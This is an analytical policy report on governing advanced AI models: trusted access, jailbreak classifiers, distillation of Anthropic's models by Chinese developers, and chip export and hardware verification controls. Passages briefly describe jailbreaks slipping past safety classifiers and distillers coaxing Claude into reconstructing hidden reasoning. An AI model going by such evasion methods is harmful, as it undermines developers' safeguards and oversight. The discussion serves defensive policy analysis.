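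Companies can manage foreign employees' access with a technology control plan, a method familiar to universities and defence contractors. Under such a plan, the company screens staff, limits what each person can access, logs what they do and holds regular audits. Just Security recommends these plans for AI laboratories. One would have let Anthropic's foreign researchers keep working on Fable's safeguards, under supervision, during the first two weeks of the order.

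Trusted access reverses the usual default by admitting only approved users. This suits a model like Mythos 5, because relatively few people need its unrestricted hacking abilities. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a similar voluntary system, in which developers can show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on a first group of trusted partners. On 26 June, another American developer released a new model to such a group at the government's request, although the developer called this a short-term step.

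The weakness of trusted access is that somebody has to choose who is trusted, and defenders who are left out may be just as exposed to attack as those included. The list of 26 June contained only American organisations. The new system may also not be entirely voluntary. At the July hearing, Kessler said that BIS could restrict the spread of a model whose developer stayed outside the system, according to S&P Global.

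Refusing particular uses affects the fewest customers, but it depends on telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. A request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an intruder. Anthropic therefore sets a "safety margin", so that its classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier should then reach only the harmless ones. Anthropic made the margin unusually wide for Fable, and the classifier it added in June blocks even more ordinary programming work. When that classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

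In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government has no standard way to judge such risks and no proportionate remedy when it finds a problem. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks that might help. The scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily people can find it.

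If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first of these, because weaker models could already do the same things. Officials could use a scale like this to ask for a better classifier in mild cases and reserve shutdowns for severe ones. They or an independent body would need to do the scoring, since a developer has an incentive to rate its own model's faults as minor.

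## How access can turn into proliferation through distillation

A customer of a hosted model doesn't receive its weights but can save every answer it gives. With enough answers, the customer can train another model to behave similarly, a technique known as distillation. If this works well, a government cannot let foreigners use its best models and also limit how many actors hold the capability independently. This is the most serious objection to controlling spread instead of access.

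### How one model learns from another

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the model being trained the student. The student starts as a base model that already writes fluently because its developer has trained it on trillions of words. The developer sends the teacher thousands or millions of prompts involving some skill, such as fixing faulty programs, and collects the answers. The developer can discard bad answers, for example by running each program to see if it works.

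The developer then fine-tunes the student on the answers that remain. Given a prompt and the start of the teacher's answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. If it gave probability p to the fragment that the teacher wrote, its error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. Training reduces this error, so the student gradually learns to write what the teacher would have written. A developer distilling its own model can also train the student on the probabilities that the teacher gave to all the other fragments. Customers of a hosted model usually see only the text, so their students learn less from each answer.

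A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a task many times and training favours the attempts that score best. The teacher can write the tasks or mark the attempts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Anthropic's Claude models to mark attempts.

Distillation tends to work best for habits that show in the teacher's text, such as breaking a problem into steps or running another program when needed. It is a poor way to pass on broad knowledge. A student model whose training data never covered a rare disease will not learn about it from answers on programming, and it may copy the teacher's confident tone without matching its competence. A small student may also lack the capacity to do everything a large teacher can.

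The student's developer still needs a good base model. The largest campaign that Anthropic has reported involved 28.8 million exchanges. If each answer was 1,000 words long, the answers would total about 29 billion words, or 0.3 per cent of a ten-trillion-word training set. Those words may be far more useful than average, but the developer still has to find the rest elsewhere and have the chips to train on it.

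Anthropic concludes that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls. That seems right for reinforcement learning, because the student model has to generate its many attempts on its developer's chips. The argument is less convincing for simple fine-tuning, which takes little computing power once the base model exists.

### What the American developers reported

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled its models, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Google described one attempt that used 100,000 queries. Anthropic, which gave the most detail, accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter seen by Reuters.

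| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers, replies acceptable to Chinese censors |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

These are Anthropic's own counts, and the company has a commercial interest in the subject. They cover only what Anthropic detected on its own models, so the real totals could be higher. Anthropic linked the February campaigns to three companies through internet addresses and data attached to the requests, and says other firms confirmed some of the links. None of the three had replied publicly to the accusation when TechInformed reported the story.

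Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A host can evidently detect distillation as it happens, but a competitor can start learning from a new model within a day of its release.

The campaigns got around an existing restriction on access, since Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

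### Kimi K3 and Fable

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable "went public on July 1" and K3 was released on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes researchers who complained that officials had not justified the accusation.

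Xian's dates leave out Fable's first release. Fable was public from 9 June until the Commerce Department's order on 12 June, and again from 1 July. Most accounts date K3's launch to 16 July, so Moonshot could have had about three days of access in June and another fifteen in July.

Moonshot could have gathered about 1.9 million answers from Fable in the three days before the June shutdown if it had matched the Alibaba campaign, which averaged 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days. That is more than half the number of exchanges Anthropic had attributed to Moonshot in February. Moonshot would then have had over a month to fine-tune K3 on the answers.

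But K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and training a base model of that size takes weeks or months. Moonshot must have done most of this work before it could learn anything from Fable. Fable could therefore have improved K3 at a late stage, but it is very unlikely that most of K3's ability came from Fable. Older Claude models could have contributed more, because Moonshot could have queried them for much longer.

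In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), repeated the accusation in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They named six companies and wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. In the section on Moonshot, they listed the models and skills involved but did not explain how they knew. One of the listed models, GPT-oss-20b, is open-weight, so Moonshot could have learned from it without using an American service.

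The agencies also wrote, mistakenly, that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until that September. Perhaps only the dates are wrong. The agencies may well have good intelligence on Moonshot, but what they wrote about it is not conclusive.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations as baseless in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Like Xian, it pointed to the short interval between the releases. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. That is an argument about double standards, and it does not show that the accusations against Moonshot are false.

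### How much distillation contributes

The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development, which is a much stronger claim than saying the companies collected a lot of answers from American models. Testing it properly would require training two copies of the same base model, one with those answers and one without, and comparing them. The Chinese developers are in the best position to do this but have little reason to publish the result.

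Benchmark scores cannot show how much distillation has helped Chinese companies, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a paper by SCSP, an American think tank that favours strong action against distillation. On the index the paper uses, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, about 3 points behind in January 2025 and about 9 points behind by November 2025. The agencies date the distillation campaigns from late 2024 at the latest, so American models pulled further ahead during a year in which distillation was supposedly under way on a huge scale. The gap might have grown more without it, but distillation was not enough to keep the Chinese companies level.

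Better evidence of how much distillation contributes may come from what happens when it gets harder. In late November 2026, people familiar with the Chinese developer Z.AI said it had fallen behind schedule on its next large model, GLM-5.5. One of them partly blamed improved safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This suggests distillation was making a real contribution. However, Z.AI released a smaller model that same week and said it performed as well as models three or four times its size. One anonymous account is thin evidence, but it does concern cause and effect.

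### What providers can do

The provider is best placed to stop distillation because it sees who opens accounts, how they pay and what they ask. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that the accusation against Moonshot, if true, shows a failure of Anthropic's security rather than a problem with open weights. He also worries that if governments restrict open models to make up for such failures, developers will have less reason to fix their security.

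Anthropic has built classifiers to detect patterns typical of distillation, such as thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill. It has tightened identity checks for the account types that fraudsters used most, including those for students, security researchers and start-ups. It also shares technical signs of distillation with other developers and cloud companies, because each sees only its own part of a campaign.

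Limits on individual accounts are less useful because the Alibaba campaign averaged only about 26 exchanges a day per account, no more than a busy programmer might send. Limits on whole organisations would also affect innocent customers. A company whose 1,000 employees each ask 30 questions a day will pass DeepSeek's reported total in a working week.

The three agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to customers they suspect of distillation, to make the answers less useful for training. This could work well against a real distiller, who would have to find the damaged answers among millions. But a wrongly suspected hospital or university would also get worse answers without knowing it. Refusing service is fairer, because the customer can appeal.

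A provider can also make distillation harder by keeping a model's reasoning private or showing only a summary. Many models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and this text is valuable training material because it contains the steps as well as the result. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot both tried to get Claude to reconstruct such reasoning, so hiding it does not prevent distillation. Honest users also lose a way to check how the model reached its answer.

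Contracts add little protection against a determined foreign competitor. Anthropic's terms forbid the kind of copying it described, but it would have to enforce them against companies in China that had used false names. Anyone who later downloads a distilled model has not signed the contract. The researchers Shen quotes also say that a model's output has no copyright, which makes it hard to call the copying theft of intellectual property. Fraud and breach of contract seem more accurate descriptions.

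### Sanctions and government action

As of June 2026, American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in Fortune. On the day of Kratsios's accusation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were possible responses to distillation that amounted to theft.

Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would do less than it might seem to. American suppliers already need a licence to send it advanced chips. Under BIS's old opinions on cloud services, the listing might not even forbid Anthropic from answering Moonshot's queries, though Anthropic already refuses to serve Chinese companies. Stout adds that a listing would not stop Americans from downloading a Chinese model, and that a ban on such downloads under the main sanctions law would conflict with that law's exemption for informational materials.

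Financial sanctions could hurt more, because they can stop Americans from doing business with a company. The threat might deter a developer that wants foreign customers or investors. But sanctions cannot recover a capability. Moonshot made K3's weights public on 27 July (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*), and punishing the company would not remove existing copies.

The government's main steps aimed directly at distillation have been milder. In a memo on 23 April, Kratsios promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate and look for ways to hold foreign companies accountable, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. Lawfare doubted that this would worry the Chinese developers. The September advisory recommends measures to providers but does not require them. The November rule on rented chips could also make distillation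 harder, though it mainly targets computing power.

Kratsios also argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better detection would probably make it harder for a developer to keep up, but the student models it already has would keep their abilities even if it lost access to the teacher model.

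In July the administration said it objected to covert distillation but supported open-weight models and legitimate distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). This policy targets how a company obtained a capability. That makes sense as a rule against fraud, but legitimate distillation would spread the same capability.

### Whether access has to stop

Some will conclude that governments have to restrict access after all. Distillation shows that hosting a model is not enough to keep its abilities in one place. If even a few million answers can help a rival catch up, a cautious government might prefer to deny the rival access.

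But the rival was already under a ban, and a stricter ban on Chinese customers would not stop people who pretend to be someone else. To keep them out, Anthropic would have to turn away everyone whose identity it could not verify, including Americans. The June order interrupted any copying of Fable for eighteen days, but only because nobody could use the model.

Restricting access makes more sense for a small number of especially dangerous models. Anthropic warned in its June letter that distillation could help China reach the level of its Mythos Preview model. But only selected partners could use that model, so Alibaba was presumably learning from weaker ones. When only a few trusted users have access, a distiller has few ways to reach the model, and the provider can monitor each user closely.

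For other models, it seems better to keep access open while controlling the volume and pattern of use. Almost no ordinary customers are trying to train a competitor, and the campaigns Anthropic found looked different from normal traffic. Blocking dangerous requests also helps, because a student model cannot copy answers that the teacher model never gives. Fable's safeguards against hacking therefore limit how much hacking a distiller can learn directly from it, although general programming skill will still carry over.

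This approach works only while distillation requires an unusually large number of answers. Google's case involved only 100,000 queries, and better training methods could reduce the number further. If a developer could copy a valuable skill with a few thousand well-chosen questions, its traffic would look like any other customer's, and providers would have to rely much more on knowing who their customers are.

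## Controls on the use of computing power

A company that has collected millions of answers from a rival's model still needs chips to train its own model on them, and many more to run that model for customers. Controls on computing power can therefore limit what a developer does with a capability even when they cannot stop the developer from acquiring it.

Lennart Heim of the RAND research institute made this case in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the start of 2025. He thought a country short of chips could probably still gather enough to train one competitive model. But with fewer chips, its developers would run fewer experiments and find fewer improvements. They might serve one million users instead of ten million, which would bring in less data and less revenue to spend on the next round of chips. AI systems also help with AI research,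 so a developer with ten times as much computing power has, in effect, ten times as many AI employees.

Models that reason at length before answering strengthen the argument. If a model takes ten seconds to answer a question instead of one, it can answer only a tenth as many questions on the same chips.

Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, said in the same interview that if the worry is how much AI a country can run, the controls are about its general productivity and no longer about particular military uses. That seems right, because a limit on quantity restricts the scale of a hospital's use as much as an army's.

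### One model and two stocks of chips

Suppose two countries have the same model, about the size of Kimi K3. The numbers below are invented, apart from the size of the model and the speed of the chips:

- The larger country has 1,000,000 H200 chips and the smaller one has 100,000.
- Each uses half its chips to run the model and half for training.
- One copy of the model occupies 24 chips, or three standard servers, which leaves some memory for the text it is working on.
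- Each copy serves 50 agents at once. An agent here means one instance of the model working through a task.
- In training, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed.

The number of agents is the number of chips set aside for running the model, divided by 24 and multiplied by 50.

| | Larger country | Smaller country |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for running the model | 500,000 | 50,000 |
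| Copies of the model | About 20,800 | About 2,080 |
| Agents at once | About 1,040,000 | About 104,000 |
| Time to train a new model with 3 × 10^26 operations | About 17 days | About 174 days |

The smaller country can still train the new model in under six months and deploy 100,000 agents. But its rival can complete ten such training runs in the same time and deploy ten times as many agents.

The value of limiting a country's total stock of chips depends on the harm. A hacking campaign that used a hundred agents would need two copies of the model and 48 chips, and someone who wanted one good answer about a pathogen would need a single copy for a few minutes. Such limits do almost nothing to prevent either. They matter much more in a long contest over research, industry or military strength, where the side with more agents gets more done.

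### DeepSeek and the efficiency objection

The usual objection is that scarcity makes engineers more efficient. If the smaller country learned to fit the model on 12 chips, it could run 208,000 agents without buying any more.

DeepSeek is the standard example. Its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model describes training the model in under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The company put the cost at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public one, and many people concluded that the chip controls had failed or even backfired.

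Heim disagreed. The controls dated only from October 2022, and their first version had a serious flaw that let Nvidia design chips such as the H800, which stayed within the limits but were about as useful as the restricted ones. The US government took a year to fix this. DeepSeek had also reportedly bought 20,000 older A100 chips before the controls tightened. On this account, DeepSeek's success showed what a Chinese company could do with good chips it had been free to buy. Heim added that training a leading system then took around 20,000 chips, which a determined company could still find, while later systems might need millions.

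This explains where DeepSeek got its chips, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a shortage may still have pushed the company's engineers towards more efficient methods. The better answer, which the Foundation for American Innovation also gives, is that efficient methods help whoever has more chips. If the larger country also learns to fit the model on 12 chips, its lead is ten to one again. American developers could read how DeepSeek had done it, but had mostly stopped publishing their own methods. Heim also argues that many efficiency gains come from large programmes of experiments, which favour the side with more computing power.

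The objection came back in 2026 with Kimi K3. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes the model as approaching the leading American systems with comparatively limited computing resources. The dispute over Moonshot's chips is partly about how limited those resources were.

Evidence of a chip shortage in China used to be mixed. Miller noted that renting chips reportedly cost less there than in the United States, which would be surprising in a severe shortage unless demand was low. More recent signs fit Heim's prediction better. Moonshot has reportedly approached European data centres about capacity, mainly to run its models but also to train them (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*).

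Heim accepts that chip controls cannot keep any particular capability scarce for long, because it needs less computing power as methods improve. He also accepts that the controls would stop working if developers found a way to build strong AI without much computing power.

### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that no one could legally sell to it, because BIS had long held that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. A new BIS rule narrows that position but does not entirely reverse it, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

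The Bureau of Industry and Security restricts the use of computing power by controlling chip exports. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will give companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau access to a "significant volume" of computing power. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, and the Bureau says it will review applications case by case.

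The rule also covers chips that have already arrived. If a data centre in Johor takes on a large Chinese customer next year, its owner or operator will need a licence, because the EAR treat a change in an item's end use as a transfer. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable".

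"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832. The threshold is therefore about 758 H200s, or a few hundred of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

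Under the assumptions of the earlier example, 758 H200s could perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. That is plenty for fine-tuning, but only about a fortieth of the 10^26 operations at which the Diffusion Rule would have started to control a model's weights. The same chips could hold 31 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 and run about 1,550 agents.

A customer might try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of ten places. The rule counts data centres together if they are "linked", meaning they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. This should catch most attempts to split up a training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It may not catch a company that only wants to run a finished model, because each copy can work alone in a separate building with a different owner. The rule therefore seems likely to restrict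 training models more than running them, although its stated purpose includes both.

BIS excluded "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show a customer, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. A Chinese online retailer can keep using many rented chips for these systems.

Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip manufacturers must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership by people in D:5 countries or Macau. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in countries subject to a licence requirement to show a manufacturer that an advanced design is not a restricted AI chip. Without that change, a Chinese company might order its own AI chips through a designer in Malaysia.

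Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

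### What the rule restricts

BIS calls the data-centre requirement an end-use control, but the label fits badly, as a few examples show. In each example, the data centre has no other customers from D:5 countries or Macau.

| Who wants the chips, and for what | Does the November rule require a licence? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese AI developer trains a model on 5,000 H200s in Johor | Yes | Headquarters and quantity |
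| A Chinese hospital group runs a diagnostic service on 1,000 H200s in Johor | Yes | Headquarters and quantity |
| A Chinese retailer recommends shoes with 5,000 H200s in Johor | No | Use |
| A Chinese weapons laboratory rents 100 H200s in Frankfurt | No, though other rules may | Quantity |
| A Brazilian university buys advanced chips for its own campus | Yes | Destination |
| An American cloud company installs 10,000 H200s in Malaysia | No, with reporting | Headquarters |

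Only the retailer's case depends on what the chips do. In the other cases, the data-centre requirement restricts who can use the chips and in what quantity. It denies the hospital group access, though its stated purpose is to prevent weapons development and cyber-espionage. BIS reviews applications one by one, so it could grant the hospital group a licence, but a data centre may well prefer a customer who doesn't need one.

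There is a strong argument for this when customers train models on rented chips. They can keep the models, so a government that wants to limit proliferation cannot wait to see what they do with them. The argument is weak when customers only run models they already have.

The requirement for five countries, by contrast, makes the Brazilian university apply for a licence to buy chips because somebody else in Brazil might resell chips to China. The university can still rent computing power from an American company's data centre in São Paulo without a licence. In practice, the rule restricts who possesses chips in these countries more than who can use them, which is consistent with controlling spread instead of access. It also sends Brazilian business to American companies.

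The rule still has a large gap. It applies only to chips that leave the United States or are already abroad, so Chinese companies can still build data centres in the country and use them from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026). This may be less harmful than it looks, because American authorities can inspect and shut down a data centre in Texas much more easily than one in Johor. However, a Chinese developer could still try to take a finished model back to China.

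### Weapons training and H200 sales

BIS had already tried something closer to a control on use. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced it would drop the Diffusion Rule, it published a policy statement on training AI models. BIS warned that existing end-use controls could require a licence if a company knew that a model would serve a weapons of mass destruction programme or a military-intelligence user. The warning covered chips exported to a foreign cloud provider that trains models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, and chips that such a provider already had. BIS also told US persons that they might need a licence to support such training.

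This guidance covers the weapons laboratory in Frankfurt, whose 100 chips fall far below the November threshold, and does not affect the hospital group. On paper, it is better targeted than the November rule, but it is harder to apply because it depends on what the cloud provider "knew". A weapons laboratory that rents chips through an ordinary software company will not explain what the model is for, and the provider may have no warning signs to follow up. The November rule avoids this problem because a provider can usually find out where a customer has its headquarters and how many chips it rents.

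In January 2026, BIS loosened its controls by agreeing to review sales of H200-class chips to China case by case. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The seller has to show that the sales will not cause a shortage for American customers. For each product, the total processing power it ships to China may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and the buyer has to screen anyone who will use them remotely. Military and intelligence uses remain prohibited.

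The cap of one half limits quantity, which follows Heim's reasoning fairly closely. But half of American sales of a popular chip could still be a great many chips. The conditions on use are also hard to enforce once the chips are in a Chinese data centre, where American inspectors are unlikely to be able to make unannounced visits.

The two policies of 2026 seem to be the wrong way round. BIS may let a Chinese company buy H200s, which nobody can take back, but it restricts the same company's rental of chips in Malaysia, which the provider could end at any time. This is partly because the rented chips are often Blackwells, which are considerably better than H200s. The policies are compatible if the aim is to keep the best hardware from Chinese developers altogether, but renting would have been safer to allow if the aim is to keep control over how they use computing power.

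### Evidence of an effect

The best-known accusation about overseas chips concerns Moonshot. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Fable. He also wrote that it had obtained servers containing GB300 chips and gained access to more GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell line, which American companies may not sell to Chinese ones.

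Kratsios stated that Moonshot had the chips, but the word "likely" shows that he only inferred what it did with them. The accusation also combines buying servers with renting them, which the law treated differently in July. Buying them would have broken the rule on companies headquartered in China, while renting someone else's was at best a grey area until November. Li (2026), in *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1*, reports that Washington was investigating the matter, and Stan reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with Kratsios.

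In November, Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips, enough to run or fine-tune a large model but probably far too few to train K3 from scratch in a few months. If the documents are genuine, restricted chips had reached China itself, a problem that a rule on data centres in other countries does not solve.

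Nanos and his co-authors at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. At two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 750,000 chips.

The public evidence from Nanos and colleagues is a mismatch in trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. Ordinary bookkeeping differences explain some of the gap. Taiwan records where it ships a product, while China records where it was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figure. The category also includes general-purpose servers, which are legal to sell. But the average server arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia costs $350,000 to $450,000, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that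 much.

They count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips. The public figures are therefore evidence of large-scale smuggling, but they support less than a third of the total estimate. The rest depends on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. If even the lower figure is right, the earlier controls let many chips through, and any Chinese success since 2022 is weaker evidence of efficiency than it seems.

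Evidence on the November rule is a few weeks old. Much of it comes from a 26 November report by Reuters, citing anonymous people familiar with Z.AI and Moonshot, which The Business Times carried. According to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, Moonshot dropped a deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia the week Washington announced the rule. The table separates what has reportedly happened from what people expect.

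| Report | Has it happened? | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI did not release its GLM-5.5 model in November as planned | Yes | Partly safeguards against distillation |
| GLM-5.5 slips from the end of 2026 into early 2027 or later | Expected | The November rule |
| The gap between Moonshot's major models grows from six months to twelve or more | Expected, if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing | The November rule |
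| Moonshot dropped its $150 million deal in Indonesia | Yes | The November rule |
| Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries | Reportedly | The risk of diversion |
| The hourly price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 to $7.19 between late October and late November | Yes | Not established |

The only missed release in the table came too early for the rule to have caused it. The rule clearly changed what companies did, since Moonshot gave up a contract and suppliers became cautious, but nobody has yet measured a delay to a Chinese model. A fall in rental prices could mean that Chinese customers are leaving the market, but prices also move for other reasons.

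Moonshot's forecast is the most striking figure, but it assumes the company loses all overseas computing power. Moonshot could still use data centres below the threshold, American data centres, smuggled chips or Chinese chips. It has some reason to sound pessimistic, since it may get more help from Beijing if it appears badly hurt, though appearing so may also put off investors. Existing rental arrangements must be licensed by 17 February, so any effect on training should become visible only later in 2027. K3 will be six months old in January, and the forecast will look much more credible if Moonshot has released no successor by the summer.

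### How anyone could verify a use

BIS's exemption for recommender systems is difficult to enforce because someone has to check how the chips are used. For example, a Chinese retailer in Johor could say that its 5,000 chips recommend shoes, but also use them to train a language model at night.

A provider can start with the data centre's own records and learn a good deal from them without reading the customer's data. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with heavy traffic between them, whereas serving a model to users occupies many small groups of chips, with a load that varies by time of day.

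Heim expects the boundary to become less clear, however, because developers increasingly use finished models to generate the data and feedback for training new ones. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing consists of running the model. A customer training a model this way might look much like one using a model to answer questions.

Monthly reports can show BIS where American companies have sent chips and help it spot a data centre that has bought far more than its customers could need, but they depend on the honesty of whoever files them. An audit is a better check. An inspector can count servers, compare serial numbers with export records and look at customer contracts, but cannot see what the chips have computed.

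Yonadav Shavit proposed a way round this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a short digital fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a full account of its training, including the data and code. Inspectors would pick some of the fingerprints, rerun the matching stretch of training and check that the result matched. If a developer had hidden a training run, some fingerprints would match nothing in its account. The method could show how a developer trained a model and how many operations the training took. It remains a research proposal, and developers would have to let a trusted party handle some of their most valuable secrets.

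Checking a chip's location is easier. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip in Johor can reply to a server in Singapore almost at once, but the same chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key.

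Much of this is already possible. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software for its Blackwell chips, which customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of location check compulsory for exported chips. But location checks only address smuggling. They would not stop a Chinese company from renting a chip in Johor, because the chip is where it is supposed to be.

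More ambitious proposals would build limits into the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, examines two. Under "offline licensing", a chip would stop working after a certain amount of use unless its owner obtained a new digital licence. The supplier could then withdraw access after delivery, which it normally cannot do. Under the "fixed set" approach, a chip could exchange data at high speed only with a small, fixed group of other chips. A hospital could run a model on such a group, but nobody could link thousands of chips to train a new model.

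*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (FlexHEG; Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes putting a second processor beside the AI chip, in a tamper-detecting casing. This processor would observe the instructions and data that pass through the chip, compare them with an agreed set of rules, and either certify that the chip had complied or block the work. The parties to the rules could later agree to change them. Two rival governments could in principle use the same system to check each other's compliance, particularly if the design were public.

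FlexHEG is still a research design. Current Nvidia chips can already sign a statement about their identity and the software that controls them, which FlexHEG requires, but they cannot check whether a training run complies with a treaty. The casing would have to withstand tampering by a government laboratory with unlimited time and plenty of spare chips to practise on. Millions of chips without the device are already in use and will stay useful for years.

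Buyers also have to trust the mechanism. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a "back door", which Nvidia denied. A chip that the US government can switch off would be even less welcome, and allies might feel about it much as they did about the June order. Buyers might more readily accept a limit that the hardware enforces and nobody can change remotely, such as the fixed set.

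Even perfect hardware would have trouble establishing a customer's purpose. It could prove that a customer used 3,000 chips for 40 days to train a model on protein data, but not whether the customer wanted a vaccine or a toxin, because that depends on facts outside the chip. Inspectors and hardware can check quantity, location and perhaps the method of training, so rules based on those are the easiest to enforce. The May 2025 guidance depends on purpose, so BIS still needs intelligence agencies, informants and providers who know their customers to enforce it.

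## What can be controlled after a model's weights are published

On 27 July 2026, Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3 for anyone to download. For the previous eleven days, it had offered K3 only as a hosted service and could have closed any customer's account. After the release, anyone who had downloaded the weights could run the model without asking Moonshot and pass it on to others.

A government can normally control access to a model, possession of its weights and their proliferation separately. Publishing the weights merges the three, because someone who had no access can then download a copy in one step, and every download may add a holder. Using the model remains partly separate from possessing it, because use still requires chips, skill and a purpose.

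A licence rule that depends on who receives a model is little use when the developer does not know who the recipients are. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once the weights are published, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, which are places that many users have to pass through and that somebody can police. Several chokepoints remain after publication, though none gives as much control as hosting the model.

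### What the developer gives up

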